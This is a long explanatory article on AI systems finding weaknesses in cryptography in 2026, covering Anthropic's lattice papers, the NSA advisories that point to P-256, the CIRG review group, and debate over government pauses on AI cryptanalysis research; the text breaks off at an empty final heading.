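The result is easy to check, and Valsorda (2026) did so in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by rewriting the procedure and getting the published seeds. He also calculated how much choice the procedure would have left the NSA. If the agency could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 usable curves from each, it had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of freedom. That would have given it a good chance of finding a weak curve only if about one curve in a billion were weak. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that outsiders would probably have noticed such a large class of weak curves. Bernstein and Lange described a more worrying method in 2017, but it needed 70 bits of freedom,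 and Valsorda considers it completely ruled out.

The program skipped some curves that seem usable, such as candidate 876 in the P-256 run, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic knows why. It skipped so few that someone is unlikely to have deliberately chosen weak curves.

The finding therefore makes it very unlikely that the NSA picked weak curves on purpose. It does not show whether the elliptic-curve problem is hard, and it is not an attack on any curve. Cook adds that the search relied heavily on brute force and does not imply that language models threaten encryption. Valsorda was pleased enough to recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later, the NSA's advice led him and others to suspect a weakness in 256-bit curves of both kinds. Such a weakness would be unrelated to the seeds.

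### Does AI have a new way into factoring?

Schneier supports his low ranking of factoring by quoting Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded Signal. Marlinspike, who says he is "very much not a mathematician", argues that a language model can draw on more specialties than any person can. He suspects that many of the new AI results in mathematics come from connecting fields whose experts rarely talk to each other. He thinks factoring offers fewer of these neglected connections because almost every mathematician knows the problem and knows that a fast method would be important. Anyone who made a relevant advance in another field would probably think, "oh, factoring!"

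History mostly supports his view, since people do seem to notice when their field has something to offer. In the mid-1980s, while other researchers were proposing elliptic curves for encryption, the Dutch mathematician Hendrik Lenstra used them to build a new factoring method. The best method in use today, the number field sieve, grew out of an idea that John Pollard circulated in 1988, which used tools from algebraic number theory. Shor found his quantum method only a few years later. But these cases also show that other fields did have useful ideas to contribute, and neither Lenstra's nor Pollard's idea was obvious to the many people who already knew about factoring.

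Recht is more suspicious of the problem and writes that factoring "has no right being so hard". Complexity theory gives some grounds for this. If the question is whether a number has a factor below a million, the number's complete list of prime factors proves the answer either way, and a computer can check the list quickly. The hardest problems with easily checked solutions are not thought to have this property, because a "no" seems to have no short proof. Two well-known problems that share the property with factoring were later proved to have fast solutions: linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits) in 1979 and primality testing (deciding whether a number is prime) in 2002. Primality testing was an ancient and famous problem, and the solution used fairly simple mathematics. But computers were already good at both problems in practice before anyone proved them easy,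 which is not true of factoring.

The AI work on factoring published by early December did not involve a better method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that September's 896-bit record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of work by one graphics processor). Based on the gap in Green's study, a 2,048-bit key would need about 35 billion times as much work, or a trillion GPU-years. Google DeepMind researchers reported in November that supervised AI agents had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Keys of that size are much shorter than currently recommended.

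### Does long study protect against AI?

Decades of study give users some protection whoever the attacker is, because people have already found many of the easier attacks and designers have chosen key sizes and curves that resist them. An AI system gains nothing by rediscovering those attacks. The July results fit this pattern, since Claude weakened HAWK and LEA far more than AES.

But people may have missed something in those decades of work that a different kind of researcher could find. Marlinspike's argument is weakest here. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was at least as famous a problem as factoring, and generations of the best mathematicians had failed to solve it since 1859. Newsroom America also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved it with Claude.

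Cook replies that proving something nearly everyone already believed does not break any encryption, because an attack needs a new idea, and he thinks that takes more creativity than settling a conjecture. He is right about the proof, since cryptanalysts could already run any algorithm whose analysis assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof does not make it faster. His claim about creativity is harder to accept, because the AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture overturned a widely held belief, and the HAWK attack relied on a symmetry that the scheme's designers had missed.

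Years of study are therefore still evidence that a system is safe, but they are weaker evidence of safety against AI than against another generation of human researchers. The amount of work done in those years may be a better guide than the number of years. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, and said that these did not affect the post-quantum standards. If the weaknesses are in elliptic curves, as Schneier inferred from the NSA's advice, AI found weaknesses in the middle of his list before the top. Elliptic curves are older than lattice cryptography, but by Green's count fewer people have tried to break them.

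## What did Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 show?

On 30 November 2026, the day Schneier ranked lattices as the easiest public-key targets for AI, Anthropic published four papers about them. One gives a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of structured lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The computing resources it needs grow far more slowly with lattice size than those of earlier attacks, but it needs much more than they do at the sizes people use. The other three papers raise confidence in unstructured lattices. Many people had expected worse because they had read over the weekend that AI had broken RSA.

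### The rumours

Most of the speculation began on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to cryptanalysis, according to Newsroom America. Two days later, according to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), he wrote that the labs would soon announce a major theoretical advance that did not immediately threaten any existing system. He had also heard countless rumours about other techniques, some of which would be an immediate threat if true.

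Over the weekend the story shifted to factoring, and then to 2,048-bit RSA in particular. Elon Musk said he had heard it "from a few people". That Monday, Germany's federal information-security agency announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim, according to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026).

In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) calls the RSA claims false, and nothing published by early December supports them. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result but it did not concern RSA. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk was a misreading of Aaronson. This was an easy mistake because Aaronson had also predicted that some of the labs' algorithms would break systems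 in use.

Recht, the factoring sceptic, complained of "irresponsible rumor mongering" in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026). Aaronson had answered similar complaints the day before in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), writing that he had simply refused to lie when readers asked him questions. He was right about the lattice result, including that it posed no immediate danger. But he mentioned it alongside rumours whose origin he admitted he couldn't trace, and most readers couldn't tell how much weight to give each.

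The paper's title leaked before the paper came out. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew about the result, posted a hash of the title on X so he could later prove he had known it. But anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the posted hash, and Michael DeBono used Gemini and Claude Fable to try plausible titles until one matched.

### The review group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) appeared on 29 November, when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website. The site had only 21 names and a space for a "forthcoming statement", which did not calm people down. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic.

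CIRG says its purpose is to review advances in cryptanalysis and help people deal with them. It advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience. Its members come mostly from universities and serve in a personal capacity. Several are lattice specialists, including Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Green and Heninger are also members. Heninger had warned that people were too complacent about hardness assumptions.

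Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG's website did not explain how the group chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. In this first case, Anthropic sent the results to several members on 16 November, and also to the US government. Many members attended a closed workshop on lattices at MIT the next day. Two weeks later, CIRG released its assessment alongside the papers.

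This arrangement depends on the AI companies, since CIRG can review only what they choose to show it. In their statement, CIRG's members predict that the attack will get better and ask NIST to standardise more schemes of other kinds. The statement doesn't read as reassurance, although members who have built careers on lattices might be inclined to offer it.

### What the papers contain

An internal research version of Claude produced the results. The main paper, whose title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, deals partly with module lattices, the structured kind that NIST's standards use. The middle size of ML-KEM, for example, has 768 unknowns in three blocks of 256, and the repetition that makes the scheme efficient is within the blocks. The block size is called the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks is the rank, *k*.

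Most practical attacks ignore this repetition and treat the lattice as if it had no special structure, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains. Claude's algorithm exploits it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

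where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in *n*, which means that it eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*.

The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, whose equations do not repeat. Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not, or a better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts all this as "meaningful evidence" for unstructured lattices.

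Anthropic said it had tested the quantum attack and concluded that nobody could extend it into a practical threat. The result had nevertheless lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company still called them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". These statements are compatible because the lower confidence concerns what someone might build on the result, while the description of the algorithms as among the strongest concerns the attacks that exist.

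Anthropic published versions of the proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the reasoning. That check matters more than usual for work on lattices. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have undermined much of lattice cryptography. Cryptographers worried about it for eight days before other researchers found an error that he could not repair.

### How an attack can be both faster and slower

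Computer scientists often use asymptotic analysis, which compares algorithms by how the work they require grows as the problem gets larger. It can be a poor guide to which algorithm requires less work at a particular size. For example, suppose that an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* operations and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). These formulas are invented and don't describe real attacks on lattices.

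| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2^64 | 2^216 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^729 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^1000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^1728 |

At *n* = 512 the new attack takes 2^217 times as many operations as the old one, but at *n* = 4,096 it takes fewer by a factor of 2^2368. Just below *n* = 1,000, both take about 2^980 operations. That is far too many to carry out, so the new attack's advantage at larger sizes is of no use to an attacker. With 2^81 operations, which would take 28 days at 10^18 a second, the new attack can handle only sizes up to about *n* = 20. The old attack handles those sizes in around a million operations.

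The designer has more reason to worry, because longer keys help less against the new attack. Doubling *n* squares the work of the old attack, but squaring the work of the new one from 2^1728 means raising *n* from 4,096 to about 35,600, almost nine times as large. The new attack could also be improved. If somebody replaced the cube in the exponent with a square, the work at *n* = 512 would drop from 2^729 to 2^81, and a previously infeasible attack would take a month.

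### CIRG's assessment

CIRG calls the scale of the real attack "galactic", a word computer scientists use for an algorithm that beats others only on inputs too large to ever occur in practice. With help from AI models, the group optimised the attack and estimated how many quantum operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000. Published estimates for breaking 2,048-bit RSA on a quantum computer are a few billion operations, or a little over 2^30. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as 2^1000 qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory, but CIRG's estimate is for operations.

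The new attack is not even an academic break of ML-KEM by the usual definitions, because it needs far more operations than the attacks already known. Reducing it to about 2^128 operations would mean dividing the exponent by at least eight. By comparison, the July attack on HAWK-512 reduced that scheme's exponent by 28 per cent.

The attack's advantage appears as the degree increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks, which steeply increases the computation the attack needs. Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". After seeing it, he added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the part of the computation that comes from the rank.

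This protection does not extend to FN-DSA, which NIST is developing from Falcon. FN-DSA moves from its lower security level to its higher one by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024. CIRG's estimate doesn't cover it. Ryan includes it and sees no practical attack, but he thinks cryptographers should reassess the key strengths of all three schemes.

CIRG considers it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack in the near future. It is not yet known whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the schemes people use. Later work has made some theoretical algorithms practical, but not others. The first provably fast method for linear programming, in 1979, was too slow to be useful, but five years later Narendra Karmarkar found one that worked well in practice. The 2002 method for testing primes has also become faster, but software still uses older tests.

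The group recommended that organisations continue moving to the post-quantum standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them, but Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this statement seems to refer only to the published lattice work, not to the separate findings AI companies had disclosed privately.

### Schneier's margin and Green's forecast

The papers support Schneier on the immediate question. A state-of-the-art model attacked the public-key family he trusts least, and no one's data is at greater risk as a result. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web, now relies on ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid with an older scheme. The risk has not grown partly because ML-KEM was designed cautiously. One original argument for building it from several smaller blocks was that a single large block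 would give an attacker more structure to work with, and the new attack is much worse at handling several blocks.

The need for a quantum computer is a less convincing reason to dismiss the attack, because ML-KEM exists to resist quantum computers. Recht, who is not frightened by quantum computers, observes that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor showed how such a machine could break it. That is a good reason for RSA users to stay calm, but a quantum attack still counts against ML-KEM.

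In the longer run the result fits Green's view better. The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so it did not undermine Schneier's argument from June that longer keys favour the defender. But the new attack's running time does not grow exponentially with the degree, so lengthening keys by raising the degree has lost most of its advantage. The defender can still add blocks, but this helps only as long as nobody finds an efficient way to handle them.

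The target also matters, because HAWK was a young scheme that few people had studied, whereas lattices had, by Green's own count, received more research effort than elliptic curves. One researcher told NPR that the attack came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, finds it remarkable that AI devised a mathematical attack that people hadn't spotted. He argues that AI is especially good at finding patterns and that hash-based cryptography has fewer of them. He has an interest in saying this, since his company, StarkWare, sells technology built on hash functions. But Anthropic's results do fit his argument, with progress against structured lattices and none against unstructured ones.

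CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that ordinary computers could run in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use an OpenAI result refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard a standard logic problem is.

Aaronson recalls asking people in 2022, when NIST settled on these schemes, why they didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, or as he puts it, "why dance on the ledge?" The answer was efficiency. FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme on unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest version, 12 times the size of ML-KEM-512's. That looked like a large increase to accept for protection against an attack nobody had found, but it looks more reasonable now.

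CIRG, whose members include Green, urged AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a failed attack on an unstructured lattice took months of work or an afternoon.

The papers have not settled either part of Green's bet with Valsorda about ML-KEM-768. But Green has until the end of 2040, and researchers now have an attack they can try to improve.

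## What is public about the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026?

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. By 7 December, neither the government nor the companies had named any affected algorithm. Many experts think the weaknesses are in elliptic-curve cryptography, mainly because of one sentence in an NSA document.

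### The statements of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which handle US classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said in a press release that "Frontier SI companies" had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". SI stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for advanced AI. The NSA warned of a "significant threat" but named no companies or algorithms. The cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calls such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

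The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. They had consulted the companies and concluded that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the government's guidance in a joint statement, without revealing anything about the discoveries.

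People found it hard to reconcile the "significant threat" in one release with the other's statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". One release was for the operators of classified systems and the other for the general public. Valsorda (2026) also notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the second phrase denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if the threat were immediate but few organisations could afford to carry it out. This reading puts a lot of weight on the word "and" in a statement that three government offices had to agree on.

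At first it was unclear whether the warning was about something new. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that it might refer to the lattice papers, but noted two signs that it didn't: the NSA had written of companies in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. NIST (2026) did not clear this up on 3 December, when it expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic". It also called for a reassessment of how long the older, quantum-vulnerable standards would remain adequate, and promised a faster timetable for retiring them. But "quantum-vulnerable" covers both RSA and elliptic curves, so it is unclear from the statement which one is affected.

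On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies confirmed that the 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries and that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed", and that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

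The weaknesses are probably in the older public-key systems, which are RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. The problem is not a programming error like the bugs AI had found in OpenSSL, and it is not in the post-quantum standards, which the companies say rest on different mathematics. AES and the main hash functions are probably unaffected too, though nobody has said so. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use the hash function SHA-3 internally, so a serious flaw in SHA-3 would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. A browser that switches to ML-KEM still encrypts its traffic with a symmetric cipher such as AES, so the switch would be a strange remedy for a weakness in AES.

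The statements do not disclose how much an attack would cost, what an attacker would need, or whether anyone has run one at full key size. They also do not disclose whether the two companies found the same weakness. The public therefore cannot tell whether the breaks are academic or practical, except by trusting the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

### What the NSA told operators to look for

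With its press release the NSA published a technical advisory, which tells operators to make an inventory of their cryptography. They should check particularly for algorithms that are in neither version of the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA), the agency's list of what it approves for national security systems. Version 1.0 has the older algorithms and version 2.0 the post-quantum ones. The advisory then gives some examples of what to look for:

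- DSA, an older signature scheme
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two larger relatives of P-256
- EdDSA, a family of signature schemes that includes Ed25519, the one based on Curve25519
- outdated versions of Diffie–Hellman
- pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves that allow extra operations

Valsorda published his reading of this list the same day. The list excludes every curve except P-384 and P-521, which points to P-256, the most common NIST curve, and the mention of EdDSA covers Curve25519. Most pairing-based systems also use groups of roughly 256 bits. He gives little weight to DSA and the outdated forms of Diffie–Hellman because they have almost disappeared from the web. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

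The advisory's treatment of RSA is the best evidence for his reading. The advisory accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for the root keys at the top of a chain of trust, and a footnote allows 2,048-bit RSA where older equipment requires it. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that this is odd if the usual strength ratings still hold.

| Algorithm | Rated strength before December | In CNSA 1.0? | December advisory |
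|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 112 bits | no | allowed for some older systems |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 128 bits | yes | acceptable for now |
| P-256 | 128 bits | no | look for it |
| Ed25519 | about 128 bits | no | look for it |
| P-384 | 192 bits | yes | acceptable for now |

Neither 2,048-bit RSA nor P-256 is on the approved list. The NSA makes an exception for 2,048-bit RSA but tells operators to look for uses of P-256, even though P-256 was thought to be the stronger of the two.

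Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a quantum computer to run it on. The NSA mentions no progress in building one. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the agency worries about adversaries who record traffic now and could decrypt it once such a machine is built.

He also sees urgency in the advisory's acceptance of hybrids, which the NSA had previously discouraged. The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519. An agency that distrusted X25519 could still accept it, because ML-KEM would be enough on its own. The change therefore suggests that the NSA is in a hurry, but not which algorithm it is worried about.

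If Valsorda is right about both kinds of curve, X25519 may fail before ML-KEM-768. He bet Green that this would happen, but he expected quantum computers to be the cause.

### Reasons for doubt

An algorithm can be missing from an NSA list without being insecure. Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, explains that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family. Ed25519 may be absent because the NSA had already chosen the NIST curves. The agency also dropped P-256 from its suite about a decade ago, long before AI models could do cryptanalysis, so the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considers the omission weak evidence of a new break. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance never describes the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway.

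Valsorda, who apologised for writing in haste, also made a small mistake that favours the sceptics. He calls Ed25519 the only EdDSA scheme in NIST's specifications, but NIST's 2023 signature standard also includes Ed448, which uses a considerably larger curve. The NSA's list covers both schemes, which suggests that it was meant to include everything the NSA has not approved rather than to pick out 256-bit curves.

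There is also an innocent explanation for the exception that puzzled Garrett. Some old equipment supports nothing stronger than 2,048-bit RSA, so the NSA has to allow that key size. If the agency knows of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384, it has no similar reason to exempt P-256.

Garrett nevertheless thinks P-256 is probably in trouble, because browser makers then began moving away from it. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed the site's key, usually with an intermediate key. Anyone who can forge that signature can impersonate any website. On 3 December the Chrome team announced that from March 2027 it would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Chrome will still accept 2,048-bit RSA keys for the same job, although P-256 is normally considered stronger. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256.

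This is better evidence than the list, because Google has been in private contact with the NSA about this research and may know what the problem is. But Google's browser team may only have drawn the same conclusion from the advisory as everyone else. Chrome will also still accept P-256 keys that belong to individual websites, though forging one of those lets an attacker impersonate only that site. Garrett could not work out how weak P-256 might be, and the browser makers have not said.

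The evidence about Curve25519 is more limited. The advisory flags it, but Chrome's announcement concerns P-256, and Garrett includes Ed25519 only by assuming that the weakness affects elliptic curves in general.

### Schneier's post and its later edit

Schneier posted his reaction early on 3 December. He had puzzled over why the NSA would send people to algorithms he considers more exposed to AI, and he found an answer in the list of things to look for. He wrote that it "implies a break to elliptic curve systems", and added, "Something's going to drop." He did not think the panicked statements were warranted, "but this seems real and important".

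Schneier's post quotes Valsorda's analysis at length, calling it "some commentary", and both men were working from the same sentence of the advisory, so the post is not independent support for the elliptic-curve reading. Schneier may have found the reasoning convincing, which would be some evidence for it given his experience, but at that point he had no other information about the weakness.

In a later edit to the post, Schneier wrote that a "reliable source" had just told him P-256 was broken. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reproduces the edit, and Soghoian also reports it. Schneier reminded readers that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. He said he did not know the details, which matter, and that other things were safe "for now". He added that the news matched what cryptographers had been guessing.

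That match is only limited support for the theory, because many people in the field had read Valsorda's post by then and Schneier does not explain how his source knew. The source may have seen the result, or may have heard the same theory from someone who sounded sure of it. Soghoian's account and the int08h post both repeat Schneier, so all three rely on one unnamed person.

Even if the source is right, the edit gives very little information about the danger, since the break could be purely academic. The phrase "other things" presumably covers RSA, but Schneier does not say whether it includes Curve25519 or the larger NIST curves. int08h mentions another anonymous source who also named Curve25519.

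P-256 is the most likely candidate, based on the advisory, Chrome's decision and Schneier's source together. The public evidence for anything beyond that is poor.

### Prince and Joyce

Two well-connected people gave the public quite different impressions. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said on X that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. Soghoian reports that Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince also suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the post-quantum standards.

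Rob Joyce, who used to run the NSA's cybersecurity work, wrote on LinkedIn that people were reading too much into the advisories. He sees the move to new algorithms as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

Prince's warning goes further than the published evidence on RSA. The NSA still recommends 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure, which would be strange if the briefing had shown that RSA was failing. But Prince was telling people what to assume, and someone planning to replace both systems loses little by assuming the worst. Joyce was talking mainly about pace. It is possible to agree with both by treating all the older systems as due for replacement without trying to replace them in a weekend.

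Soghoian warns that remarks like these may or may not draw on private information. Joyce has left the NSA, so his calm could reflect a good understanding of how the agency writes, something he has heard, or neither. The specialists interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) were closer to Joyce in tone. They said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway. Two days later the AI companies confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses. A weakness can fall well short of cracking anything, so this does not refute the specialists, but it makes their advice to move quickly more important than their reassurance.

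### The pause in AI cryptography research

While experts tried to work out what the companies had found, reporters learned that the companies had stopped looking for weaknesses. The Information reported first, on 30 November, that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He asked them to "tread carefully", because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to the passage that int08h quotes, his warning covered factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem.

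Chen's list doesn't show what OpenAI had found, because it seems to include every problem that would be dangerous to solve. Nearly all the public-key cryptography in use depends on at least one of the first three problems, and a fast method for the fourth would solve the other three as well.

Three more reports followed within a week, and Constantin (2026) gives their order in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays further details from that story. The agency wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that coordinated with the NSA, and it made the request before the November rumours about RSA began.

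In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) traced the affair to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. He writes that they had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He does not say whether they would need that power to find a better attack or to run one they already had. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei adds that the NSA's public warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

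Reuters reported the same day that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions. Its story, carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources. They describe three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.
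- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused at the NSA's request, Google in November and Anthropic in October. VandeHei was less sure that all three had. Anthropic still published its lattice papers on 30 November, so any agreement it made did not stop all publication. Soghoian writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Reuters describes companies complying with a request, and could not establish whether the new proposals would be binding or who would enforce them.

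The third proposal is already partly in effect. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent anyone from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Would the restrictions work?

The US government has tried to control cryptography before. In the 1980s, according to int08h, the NSA wanted a standing committee to review academic cryptography papers before publication. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent three years under federal investigation after it spread abroad. Schneier's own *Applied Cryptography* became a test case when the engineer Phil Karn could freely export the printed book but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed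 these rules in 2000, and the new proposals would be the strictest since then. According to Reuters, the government has rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science.

The case for restrictions is better than it was in the 1990s in at least one respect. The rules then mostly kept people from using good encryption, whereas the aim now is to keep people from learning how to break encryption before its users have replaced it. Publishing a practical attack on P-256 now would be irresponsible, if one existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a 6 December podcast that the government was right to make these decisions, and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

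But stopping the research is different from keeping an attack secret, which gives people time to change their systems. A pause in research leaves any other weaknesses in place and defenders knowing less about them. The NSA's advice depends on 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 being safe enough for now, and the obvious way to check is to have the best available models try to break them. The small team that the New York Times describes could do some of this, but outsiders would not see the results, and CIRG had just asked the companies to publish more about their failed attempts.

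The restrictions also assume that other countries cannot reach the same results by themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The industry figures and independent experts in Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) also say that controls would harm national security.

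One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, so they don't show that a Chinese laboratory is 90 days from finding the same weaknesses. But if they are roughly right, a delay of that length uses up most of the American lead.

A more useful comparison is differential cryptanalysis, which IBM secretly knew about roughly 16 years before academic researchers did. This time, two companies separately found weaknesses within what they call "recent months". They may have found different weaknesses, and the discoveries are not fully independent because the companies' models probably learned from much the same literature. Even so, expecting such a secret to last for years would be optimistic.

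Clearances would also create problems for American AI companies, which employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or take them off the work. One source told Reuters that the government might classify research by some non-American cryptographers, who would then lose the right to read their own work.

### Who should know?

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects to the silence around the existing findings as much as to the limits on new research. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and cryptographers who speak out would risk losing access to information about the most significant event of their careers. Everyone else has to make do with an NSA advisory. He calls it the most useful source of technical information, even though much of the field regards the agency as a malicious actor.

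He worries that this will lead to a rushed upgrade. Before the year 2000, organisations spent years planning and testing repairs to software that stored years as two digits. Replacing the world's cryptography in a panic would be a task of similar scale without that preparation, and it could take important systems offline. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

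He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If they have always existed, the agency's very large staff of mathematicians could have found them first, but no public evidence shows that they did. The question still matters for the proposed rules, because the NSA's job is to break other people's encryption as well as protect American systems. A guaranteed first look would let it learn of each new weakness before most of the people exposed to it. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use, but Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy.

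Briefing more people would increase the risk of a leak, and confirming which algorithm is affected would show attackers where to look. Confirmation would help attackers less now than on 1 December, because the NSA's own list has already drawn everyone's attention to P-256, but they would still learn that they are not wasting their time. Defenders would learn whether to start with P-256, Curve25519 or something that nobody has guessed.

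CIRG's review of the lattice papers is a recent precedent. Several of its members had the results for two weeks, and although the title leaked, nothing public suggests that the mathematics did. That attack endangered nobody, so a leak would have done little harm. If the weakness were in something people use, the reviewers would have to keep quiet for longer, and the government would need to let them at least name the affected systems before it let anyone explain why they are affected.

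## What should users of encryption do now?

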